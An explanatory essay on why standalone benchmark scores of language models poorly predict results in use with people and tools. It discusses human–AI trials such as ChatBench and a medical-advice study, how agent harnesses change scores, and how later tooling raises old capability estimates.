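# Why testing a language model alone does not predict what it does in use with people and tools

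## What a capability test measures and what it leaves out

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to turn input text into output text. Developers and outside evaluators usually measure its ability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. They give the model each task, score its answers and publish the share that are correct. The model's effects in the world depend on how people use it. They ask it things in their own words, often through software that lets it search the web or edit files, and then act on the answers or ignore them.

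*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested two 2024 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both alone and with people. It used 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. When the models worked alone and could answer at length, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher on average. The researchers then recruited 650 online workers to answer the same questions after chatting with one of the models. The gap between people using GPT-4o and people using Llama was 9 points when they could go straight to the chatbot, and 5 points when they first had to try the question themselves.

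The same pattern held for individual questions. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and the accuracy of people using that model was about 0.45. With sampling noise alone, the correlation would have been at least 0.88. The exact figures may not apply elsewhere, because the workers did not choose the questions and newer models have long since surpassed the two tested. But both measurements used the same questions and models, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. A trial of medical advice by Bean and colleagues found a much larger difference.

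### The basic terms

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a model, a harness and an agent. The *model* is the trained language model itself, which has no memory from one call to the next and cannot act on its own. The *harness* is the software that passes the model's requests to tools such as a web browser or a terminal, manages the text the model receives at each step, and runs this process in a loop. Together they make an *agent*, which can take many steps and change files, websites or other systems. Some authors call the harness a "scaffold", and Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent", so anyone comparing two results for "agents" has to check what each team built around the model.

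MMLU is a *static evaluation*, a test that gives a model fixed inputs and scores its outputs without involving a person. The chats in ChatBench form an *interactive evaluation*, which scores what a person and a model achieve together over a conversation or task, or how it affects the person. The *evaluation–deployment gap* is the difference between performance on a test and performance in use.

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show its best performance through prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training. Even on a multiple-choice test, a model's score depends on how the tester chooses to ask the questions. When Chang and colleagues made models answer with only a letter, as several public leaderboards do, the scores differed from the accuracy of people using those models by 21 points on average. Letting the models write freely reduced the gap to 10 points.

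*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise use. The most trustworthy way to measure it is a *randomised trial*, in which researchers randomly assign people or tasks to AI or to no AI (the *control group*), so they can attribute the difference in results to the AI. ChatBench also includes people's unaided answers. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* and put the gain from AI assistance at 21 points.

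### Levels of measurement

In their introduction to *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation* (2026), Chen, Rabanser and colleagues sort evaluations into three levels of scope: what agents can do, how they interact with people, and how they affect institutions and incentives. They warn that a result at one level may not carry over to another. It also helps to separate the model from its tools, and the single organisation from the whole population, which makes five levels. An imaginary tax-help service shows what each level adds.

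- With the model alone, evaluators put several hundred tax questions to it and count the correct answers.
- Tools add a calculator and a search of the current tax code. Arithmetic slips mostly disappear, and a new kind of error becomes possible, such as retrieving last year's rules.
- A person adds the choice of what to mention and what to believe. Someone who does not know that a house move matters will not bring it up.
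- An organisation adds procedures. If every return still waits four days for a partner's signature, a draft that takes ten minutes instead of two hours changes little for the client.
- A population adds reactions and shared errors. One misread rule now turns up in a million returns at once, and the tax office may change how it audits.

At each step from benchmark to everyday use, something that the narrower test held fixed can change. A benchmark fixes the wording of the question, which filers choose for themselves when they use the tool. A trial with filers still fixes the office routine, which the firm may later rearrange around the tool. Good results at one level can therefore be followed by no benefit at the next. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without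 it 74%, which was not a significant difference, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Chen and colleagues cite a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit evaluator, in which software developers unexpectedly took longer over their tasks when they used AI tools. The tools dated from early 2025, so the effect of current ones might differ.

The last step, from individuals to society, is the hardest to measure. *Critical human-AI use scenarios and interaction modes for societal impact evaluations* (2024) argues for testing models with people but concedes that findings about individuals are difficult to generalise to society. One reason is that a trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. If the tax office changes its audits for everybody, the change affects both groups, and the comparison cannot detect it.

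### When the better model gives the worse result

Suppose the tax service can choose between two models. Model A answers more test questions correctly, at once and in the vocabulary of the tax code. Model B makes more mistakes but often asks for a missing fact before it answers. Accountants supply every relevant fact unprompted and read the vocabulary with ease. First-time filers do neither. The invented results, in share of questions that end with the right answer, are these:

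| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90% | 80% |
| With accountants | 95% | 88% |
| With first-time filers | 60% | 72% |

A leads by 7 points with accountants but trails by 12 with first-time filers. Statisticians call this an *interaction effect*, meaning that the effect of one factor (the model) depends on another (the user). If each result were the model's contribution plus the user's, A's lead would be the same in both rows.

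A single score for each model therefore cannot rank A and B correctly for all users. Ranking A higher is wrong for first-time filers, and ranking B higher is wrong for accountants. If the scores are averaged across users, the ranking depends on the mix of users, which can change after release. If a share *p* of the users are accountants, A's average is 60 + 35*p* and B's is 72 + 16*p*, so A ranks higher only when accountants make up more than about 63% of users.

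Many interactions are milder than this. In ChatBench, GPT-4o's average lead shrank but did not reverse, so a buyer who relied on the benchmark would still have picked the more helpful model but overestimated its advantage. Reversals do occur. When Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents between 5 and 20 minutes for scientific tasks, extra time raised the scores of agents built on their largest model and lowered the scores of those built on the two smaller ones, although all of them finished more often. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) reports up to 9% higher accuracy for human–AI teams when the AI combined specialised components in place of a standard model, even though each component alone was less accurate than that model.

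Kong and colleagues work out one way in which a stronger AI could hurt. A person has to decide between two answers. She holds some evidence, the AI holds some, and a share λ of the AI's evidence is evidence she already has. If she overlooks the overlap, she adds the AI's evidence to her own with a weight β (her trust in the AI, with 1 for full trust) and counts the shared part twice. Write τ_H and τ_A for how informative her evidence and the AI's are. Her chance of being right then rises and falls with

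r = (τ_H + βτ_A) / √(2(τ_H + β²τ_A + 2βλτ_A)).

A more capable AI increases both the signal in the numerator and the noise in the denominator. The last term under the root is the penalty for double counting. When λ is greater than 1 − β/2, the noise grows faster at first, so improving a weak AI makes the person less accurate. For someone who fully trusts the AI (β = 1), this happens when the overlap λ is more than half. The same upgrade can help another user, because someone with less overlap gains from every improvement.

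The formula also shows how limited this mechanism is. If a person is right 84% of the time alone, trusts the AI fully and shares 90% of its evidence, her accuracy falls no lower than about 83%. It reaches that low when the AI's evidence is still less than a third as informative as hers, and rises again as the AI's evidence becomes more informative. The ChatBench workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, which puts the threshold for λ near 0.86, and the overlap in those data was fairly small. Double counting is therefore unlikely to explain large losses. There is more evidence for the broader pattern. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises, found that human–AI combinations tended to beat the better of the two partners when the human was stronger alone, and to do worse than the better partner when the AI was stronger.

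### Best performance, usual performance and consequences

A capability test measures the best a model can do, which is often not what people need to know. It matters to anyone worried about a determined user, who will try many prompts and keep the one that works. Testers have to elicit the model's best performance, so a failure may only mean that they did not try hard enough.

What a model can do can differ greatly from what it usually does. If an agent completes a task in 30% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The agent is therefore nearly reliable for someone who can run it ten times and recognise the good result, but it fails 70% of the time for someone who runs it once and trusts the output. Results vary widely between runs in practice, so a single run is weak evidence of either an agent's best or its usual performance.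 Wiedmann and colleagues ran each of 432 configurations five times per task, and among serious attempts about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs of the same configuration.

The effect of using a model depends on what people would have done without it. A model that answers 90% of tax questions correctly does harm on average if it replaces an accountant who gets 95% right, but a great deal of good if it replaces guessing. A static test has no control group, so the model's score is the same in both cases. The score is also a weak guide to where people will gain most. In ChatBench, the correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and people's improvement on it was below 0.3. Even predictions that also used people's unaided accuracy had a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.63 with the result. For effects on the users themselves, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on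 Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) calls capability "a poor proxy for human impact", since models with similar scores can behave differently towards the same person.

### Realism and cost

The complaint that technology tested by itself disappoints in use is older than language models. In 2000 Ackerman, a researcher on computer-supported work, described a lasting gap between what people need where they use a system and what the system can provide, because human activity is flexible and computation is rigid. Liao and Xiao (2023) applied his idea to language models in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*. They judge an evaluation by how closely the test situation resembles the real one (context realism) and how closely the measure reflects what people there need (human requirement realism).

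One example is a model that summarises old emails and chats to help the reader write the next message. A standard benchmark might compare the model's summary of a news article with a sentence by a journalist, so both the source text and the standard for judging the summary are far from the real case. Raters who judge fluency and coherence come closer to what readers want, but they don't know what message the reader has to write. A field study, in which people use the summaries in their own correspondence, comes closest to real use in both respects but costs the most.

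In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction between three kinds of effect. First-order effects are a system's immediate outputs, such as a correct or a biased answer. Second-order effects are the longer-term results of deployment, including changes in how people behave and work. Third-order effects are broader changes that follow from AI's role in society. They argue that benchmarks address first-order questions. This distinction is separate from the five levels of measurement, because adding a person to a test does not make it long-term. An hour with a chatbot on a set task, as in ChatBench, reveals little about the effects of a year of use.

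Static tests are still useful. They are easier to run at scale than studies with people. Chang and colleagues collected almost 119,000 answers from the models alone, 50 for each question under each way of asking, compared with 7,336 conversations with people over three rounds of recruitment. Another laboratory can repeat a static test by giving the same inputs to next year's model. Every model also faces the same questions, so no difference in score can come from one model having had better users. More realistic tests lose some of that control, as Liao and Xiao acknowledge. Static tests best predict what a model does in use when software calls it on standard inputs and no person comes between the output and its use.

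Liao and Xiao accept low-cost tests for rejecting weak designs early, or for a first academic paper on a new algorithm. They object when an organisation releases a system widely based on such tests alone, without trials, field testing or other work with the people who will use it.

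## How tools and the software around a model change what it can do

An agent's benchmark score depends on both the model and its harness, the software around the model. A coding product gives the model access to a terminal and the user's files, while an office assistant gives it access to a mailbox and a calendar. Moving the same model from one harness to another can change its score by less than one point or by more than thirty.

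### The loop, step by step

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines a harness as three procedures that run a model on a task. The store s_t holds everything the harness has saved by step t, such as the history, the files, the plan and the remaining time. Procedure C selects the model's input text from this store, c_t = C(s_t). The model m then produces an action a_t, which may be a request to use a tool, by sampling from its probability distribution π_m(· | c_t). Procedure U carries out the action, collects the result and updates the store to s_{t+1}. Procedure T decides whether to stop or repeat the loop. The model supplies only the action, although some harnesses also call it for side jobs such as summarising.

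The way a harness builds the context matters most in long tasks. Wang and colleagues built a test harness in which they could switch off one mechanism at a time, and limited each request to 65,536 tokens (roughly, word fragments). In one set of tasks, the agent used hospital web portals to do things like resolve a refused insurance claim. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model anyone can download and run, completed 44% of these tasks when the harness summarised older history. Without summarising, the history exceeded the limit in 67 of 72 runs and the success rate fell by 39 percentage points.

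Shortening the history can also harm the model's work. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examined 237 runs of the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash in a harness called Nanobot. In 38 of them, the harness replaced a tool's result with a notice before the model received the result. In one of these runs, the agent repeatedly read the same source files in small pieces and did not write the first line of its solution until request 46.

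A tool call can fail simply because the model uses the wrong name. Another model in the same study, Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 65.1 out of 100 in the harness OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. In the runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, it made 69 calls to tools that Goose does not have, 68 of them to "read" or "read_file". OpenCode has a tool called "read", but in Goose a model has to open text files through the command line, which other models did.

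Once a result comes back, someone or something has to check it. When Wiedmann and colleagues added a prompt instruction not to submit without convincing evidence, the share of runs that checked an answer against a reference rose only from 19%, with no such request, to 22%. They then added a tool that scored the agent's current answer against the true solution, and that share roughly tripled. Scores also rose on every task for both models they tried. Real users have no such tool, so the gain is an upper limit on what weaker checks could achieve.

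A harness can also do so much of the work that the model hardly affects the result. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found this in a benchmark where agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The harness repeated failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Two leading models both averaged 97.5 points, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring added to the problem because it graded the form of a submission and did not check whether the records were real. When the researchers left these decisions to the models and compared the records with the true ones, the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1.

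The rule for stopping a run determines whether there is an answer to score. ZeroClaw, one of the five harnesses that Wang and colleagues compared, hit the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 clinical-calculation runs with Qwen3.6. On calculation and record-search tasks, the share of runs that ended with an answer differed between harnesses by up to 54 points, but on the questions that every harness answered, scores mostly differed by 2 to 6 points. Much of the apparent difference in ability therefore came from whether the agent submitted an answer. How long an agent kept working also depended on the model. When the researchers removed a written plan that the harness showed at every turn, GPT-OSS-120B gave up after a median of 63 turns on the web-portal tasks, down from about 176, and its success rate fell by 18 points. Qwen3.6 did about as well on those tasks without the plan.

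### Dividing the variation between model and harness

To measure how much the harness matters overall, researchers run every model in every harness several times. Wang and colleagues write the score of model *m* in harness *h* on run σ as

y_mhσ = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε_mhσ.

Here μ is the overall mean, α_m is how far the model's average lies above or below it, and β_h is the same for the harness. The interaction effect γ_mh is how much better or worse a particular pair of model and harness does than those averages imply. The last term, ε_mhσ, is how far a single run lies from its pair's average.

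Squaring each term and adding it up over all runs gives four sums of squares, SS_M, SS_H, SS_MH and SS_E. If every pair has the same number of runs, they add up exactly to the total variation SS_T. The *harness share* is then

(SS_H + SS_MH) / SS_T.

It includes the interaction because both parts would vanish if every model ran in the same harness. An invented example has two models, two harnesses and two runs of each pair:

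| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Model's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 58, 62 | 64, 68 | 63 |
| Model B | 38, 42 | 56, 60 | 49 |
| Harness's mean | 50 | 62 | 56 |

The models lie 7 points either side of the overall mean and the harnesses 6 points either side. If these effects simply added, Model A would score 56 + 7 − 6 = 57 in Harness 1. It averages 60, so the interaction is 3 points, as it is in size in the other three cells. Every run lies 2 points from its pair's average. With eight runs, the sums of squares are SS_M = 8 × 7² = 392, SS_H = 8 × 6² = 288, SS_MH = 8 × 3² = 72 and SS_E = 8 × 2² = 32, for a total of 784. The model accounts for 392/784, or 50%, of the variation. The harness share, which includes the interaction, is (288 + 72)/784, or 46%.

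That share depends heavily on which models are in the table. If a much weaker model replaced Model B and scored 30 points lower throughout, the harness share would drop to 8%, even though switching harness would still change each model's score by the same amount. If Model B's original scores were instead 14 points higher, so that the two models had the same average, the share would rise to 92%.

### The same model in different harnesses

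On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. That difference of 9.5 points is about twice the spread among the six leading models in SEAL, which scored within 4.9 points of one another. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, take these figures from a leaderboard kept by a software vendor, Morph. They also cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in several harnesses. On a small set of programming tasks there, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness called SWE-Agent and 34% in the leaderboard's general-purpose harness. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and OpenAI's o4-mini fell by nearly 48 points. Different teams built these harnesses with different budgets, so the figures show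 that the harness mattered but not which part of it.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra, both published the day it launched in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000 in the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. It scored 99.9% for about $19,000 in the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations.

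Astra gained more from keeping its reasoning than from doing more of it. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its result at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Many news reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was tested in the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% there. Astra was still far better, but more than a third of the reported gap came from the change of harness.

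Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran a controlled test of three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, using three harnesses they built. The minimal harness had no retries, checks or context compression. The fullest had all three and could also return to an earlier state after a mistake. On 100 programming tasks, changing the harness changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness changed the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The average variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the average variance across models.

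The ranking of two models reversed in six of the nine comparisons between harnesses. Three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, equal to one task in one of two runs, so chance may have produced some of them. The researchers restrict their claim to long tasks and models of similar ability.

### Studies in which the model matters more

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. Each model ran in both a common harness and its own developer's harness, with three trials of each task. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, they found that the range of model effects (0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1) was 5.2 times the range of harness effects (0.087). They chose models at several levels of capability, from Claude Opus 4.6 down to the very small GPT-5 nano. They did not run any model in a rival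 developer's harness, so they could not detect a poor match between the two.

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, November 2026) tested twelve models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with 53,100 runs in all. The 100 tasks are everyday requests in a workspace of messy files. In one, the agent has to find a restaurant that all the guests can reach, afford and eat at. A saved page lists one venue as open, but an email shows that it is closed that evening. Average scores ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across models, but only from 42.9% to 45.2% across harnesses. Among the eleven models that ran in every harness, the model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores, the harness for 0.36% and the interaction between them for 4.0%.

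Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses. It ranked first by only a hundredth of a point, so its rank means little. For prediction, it is more useful to know how far a model's score in each harness differed from that model's average. The typical difference was 1.4 points in OpenClaw and 4.7 in Claude Code. Someone who predicted scores from a model's average alone would usually have been within a few points, but would have overestimated Meta's Muse Wonder Full in Claude Code by 9 points.

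### Why the studies disagree

The same arithmetic can be applied to the published averages of several studies, and to subsets of their models:

| Study | Models included | Harness share |
|---|---|---|
| Koc and colleagues | Eleven, weak to strong | 4% |
| Koc and colleagues | The top five | 34% |
| Koc and colleagues | The top three | 98% |
| Wang and colleagues | Five downloadable models | 24% |
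| Yao and colleagues | All ten | 49% |
| Yao and colleagues | Eight, without the two run locally | 69% |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Three closely matched | 97% |

Only Wang and colleagues separate out run-to-run variation, so the other shares are a little too high. But leaving out the weaker models raises the share in ShellBench from 4% to 98%, with the same harnesses, tasks and scoring, so the choice of models explains most of the disagreement. For a buyer deciding between a small, cheap model and a leading one, it is mainly the model that matters, but the harness matters far more when choosing among the three leaders, whose averages are 1.1 points apart. In ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 4.3 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 in the Pi harness but 7.6 points lower in Claude Code.

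A single model that works badly with some harnesses can also distort the result. Yao and colleagues ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general tasks, once each. Excluding Qwen3.8, which did badly in Goose and Nanobot, lowers the share attributed to the harness from 49% to 29%.

The maturity of the harnesses clearly affects how many points separate their averages, but it affects the shares less. The three harness averages in the test by Zhang, Xu and colleagues span 10 points, or about 5 without the deliberately minimal harness. The five finished products in ShellBench span 2.4 points. In Harness-Bench, five of the seven harnesses have averages within a point of each other, and Goose and Nanobot trail them by several points. But the 97% share barely changes without the minimal harness, because the models are so evenly matched, so maturity cannot explain it.

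Wang and colleagues test most cleanly whether the kind of task matters, because they used the same five models and five harnesses throughout. When the agent had to find a fact somewhere in 70 to 100 sessions of a patient's history, the harness share was 40%. The harness mattered much less on clinical calculations, where the variance across harnesses was 0.18 times the variance across models, compared with 0.64 times for the patient histories. Success was rare on long data-processing tasks, and chance accounted for 40% of the variation in those results, slightly more than the model did. Tasks in which an agent must carry information over many steps seem to depend more on the harness. The large gap on ARC-AGI-3 and the small one in ShellBench, where the median run took under three minutes, both fit this pattern.

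Strict scoring can widen the differences between harnesses. With the model GLM-5.3, average scores in Harness-Bench differ by up to 8.5 points between harnesses, but the share of tasks completed in full differs by 13.5 points. ShellBench passes a task only if the agent meets every criterion. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right venue, but 331 failed only because they did not name the files they relied on. GPT-6.1 Sol failed for this reason alone in eight of nine attempts in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues dropped the criteria about sources and outdated information, Codex moved from fourth place to first.

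Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the harness will still matter as models improve, because recovering from an error depends on the software that detects it and reports it back. Evidence on whether stronger models are less sensitive to the harness is mixed. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less across harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76). In ShellBench the stronger models varied more, with a median spread across harnesses of 9.9 points for the top five and 6.2 for all eleven. Partial credit may explain some of this disagreement. The best model in Harness-Bench had stable average scores, but its rate of full completion still varied by 9 points. Very weak models also have little room to fall on a pass-or-fail test, because their scores are already close to zero.

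When someone has to choose without testing every pair of model and harness, a wrong match usually reduces performance only modestly. Yao and colleagues picked the best harness for each model on one set of tasks, then tried those choices on other tasks. Compared with using one good harness for all models, this raised full completion by about 2.6 points and left average scores almost unchanged. The choice of harness can affect price more. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Nanobot cost almost three times as much per task as OpenClaw and completed fewer tasks.

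### Instructions, time and chance

Even with one model in one harness, somebody still decides what to tell the agent and how long to let it run. Wiedmann and colleagues, in the October 2026 study that separated models from agents, varied five settings on four scientific tasks. Three of the tasks required the agent to find and operate a published specialist model, for example to estimate the distances of galaxies from images or to predict how RNA molecules fold. The settings were:

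- information, from the bare task to a full recipe (four levels)
- whether the model reasons in writing and keeps that reasoning (three)
- how firmly the prompt asks for checks (four)
- time, at 5, 10 or 20 minutes
- model size (three)

Five runs of each of the 432 combinations on four tasks come to 8,640, and further experiments brought the total to 18,240.

They scored each run by how much of the gap it closed between the model alone (B) and the specialist (R). This is (S − B)/(R − B), where S is the agent's score, so 0 means the agent did no better than the model alone and 1 means it matched the specialist. Information had the largest effect on all three tasks. Going from the worst level of information to the best moved the average by 1.5 to 1.9 times the spread between repeated runs, compared with 0.2 to 1.3 times for model size and 0.1 to 0.3 times for time. Agents with better instructions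 also finished sooner, cost less and predicted their own scores more accurately.

More than half of the variance came from chance differences between runs of the same configuration. The share was about 61% among all completed runs and 54% among serious attempts.

The main experiment used three sizes of a single model family, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, so its "model effect" is an effect of size within that family. The researchers repeated the experiment with Step-3.7-Flash, for which information again mattered most, and Claude Sonnet 5, for which time mattered most and information came second. The ranking of the settings therefore depends on the model, and a team that has tuned its instructions for one model cannot assume that the same priorities hold for the next.

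The fourth task shows how a tool can make a capable model worse. On their own, the Qwen models correctly answered 96.7% of its 152 multiple-choice astronomy questions. The harness contained AstroSage, an older specialist model that gets 67.1% right. Agents used AstroSage in 99.8% of runs, including nearly all of those where the instructions did not mention it, and averaged 68.5%. Nobody could have predicted that drop from the models' scores without the tool, or from knowing that the agents had access to more resources.

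### What later tools do to an old score

A score measures what a model can do with the tools available when it was tested. If people later improve the software around the model, it can do more without retraining.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure these effects in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed published improvements of five kinds: tools, prompting methods, harnesses, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating training data. To compare them, they asked how much more computing power a developer would need to use in training to get the same improvement. Let S(C) be the score of a model trained with computing power C, and S⁺(C) its score with the enhancement. The *compute-equivalent gain* is the factor G for which S(G × C) = S⁺(C). For example, if every tenfold increase in training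 computing power adds 10 points, a search tool that adds 7 points has a gain of 10^0.7, or about 5.

Most of the surveyed enhancements had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. When an enhancement needed further training, that training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimates came from other people's benchmark results, and the models are now several generations old. Developers have since trained reasoning and tool use into the models themselves, so additions made today may not produce the same gains.

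Results from 2026 are reported as changes in score rather than training compute, but they show that large gains are still possible. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled once the harness kept its reasoning and compressed long conversations. The model solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. OpenAI chose the example and had an interest in a higher score, although ARC Prize's own results for Astra show the same pattern. Gains elsewhere were smaller. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite an automated method that revised the harness around GPT-5.4 and raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0%.

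A failed test therefore shows only that the model could not do the task in the harnesses that the testers tried. This conclusion weakens as harnesses improve, and the developer does not control how fast that happens because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, many different people can build such additions. A later harness is more likely to raise the best achievable score than to lower it, since users can keep the old one, but the size of the gain is much harder to predict. Keeping a model's reasoning between requests raised scores by more than 30 points in games that depend on remembering earlier events, but it may add almost nothing on a two-step task.

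## What people tell a model and what they do with its answers

Some of the best evidence on how people use a model's answers comes from medicine. Someone with a worrying symptom has to decide, without expert knowledge, what to tell the model and what to believe, and doctors can agree in advance on what a good answer would be.

### A trial of medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about an illness. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed on the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed which of five levels of care was right: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors,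 who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider. Each scenario included unnecessary details, so readers had to work out what was relevant.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups had to consult a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. Command R+ searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or a trusted website, most often the National Health Service's. Participants then chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The named conditions counted as correct if they included at least one from the doctors' lists. Each group supplied 600 answers, at most two per person.

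When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios and asked the same two questions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people using chatbots (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that the control group succeeded a little under half the time. They were also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags. The control group and the chatbot users did not differ significantly on the level of care, and all four groups tended to underestimate how serious the case was.

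For a patient, the level of care is the more important of the two answers, because it decides whether someone with a brain haemorrhage gets to hospital. The chatbots gave no measurable benefit on this decision, but the trial does not show that they made it worse. The chatbots' own advice was also less accurate on this question, so even a participant who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would have chosen the wrong level of care more than four times in ten.

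The participants were not ill, which limits how far the trial's results apply to real patients, as Ethan Goh, who leads a network for AI evaluation at Stanford, points out in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. People may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Someone in pain knows things about the pain that no written scenario contains, but may also be too frightened to describe them well, so it is hard to say whether real patients would get better or worse results.

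### Where the correct answers got lost

To find out where things went wrong, Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions. The results for the three models were:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation mentions a relevant condition | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions per participant's answer (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

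On average, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations. The drop from 95% to 69% happened before participants had any correct suggestion to accept or reject. The rate then fell to at most 34.5%, so at most about half of the conversations that mentioned a relevant condition led to a correct answer.

This calculation credits every correct answer to the chatbot, although some participants must have recognised a cold or hay fever without help. If so, fewer than half of the conversations that could have helped the participant did.

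The two losses did not affect the three models equally. Command R+ was the weakest of the three when tested alone. In conversation it suggested a relevant condition most often, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions. The differences in the conversations are within the margin of error, so they may be due to chance. Even so, the first row of the table would not have helped anyone predict the third.

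The researchers also read 30 conversations closely, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the chatbot needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Several people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the chatbot little opportunity to suggest other causes. One participant seems to have held back details in order to check the chatbot's suggestions against them.

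The chatbots also made mistakes. Two of them began with correct suggestions but added wrong ones once the participant gave more detail. Two others focused on a single term that was not central to the case, in one conversation "Saudi Arabia". Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report, describes two participants with the same haemorrhage scenario. The chatbot correctly sent the one who described the "worst headache ever" to hospital, but advised the one who described a "terrible" headache to lie down in a dark room.

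The second loss seems to come mostly from participants' difficulty choosing among the conditions the chatbots suggested. The chatbots offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Participants had asked for help because they could not tell these conditions apart, and a list of possibilities left them with much the same difficulty. One of the trial's authors, a general practitioner, adds in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants did not always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis.

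### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often support claims about medical chatbots with scores on licensing exams. Bean and colleagues checked whether such scores would have predicted their results. They took 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. For each scenario, they compared each model's score on the related questions with the results of the people who used that model.

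The models mostly passed the exam by the usual standard of 60%. Their exam scores were higher than the participants' results in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for the level of care. The bigger problem is that exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the participants' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam while its users scored below 20%. If the exam scores had always been too high by the same amount, they could still have shown where users would struggle.

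Bean and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and let it consult each of the three models. Across 300 such conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time. The second figure is almost the same as for the models alone, so for choosing the level of care, adding a simulated conversation made the test hardly any more realistic.

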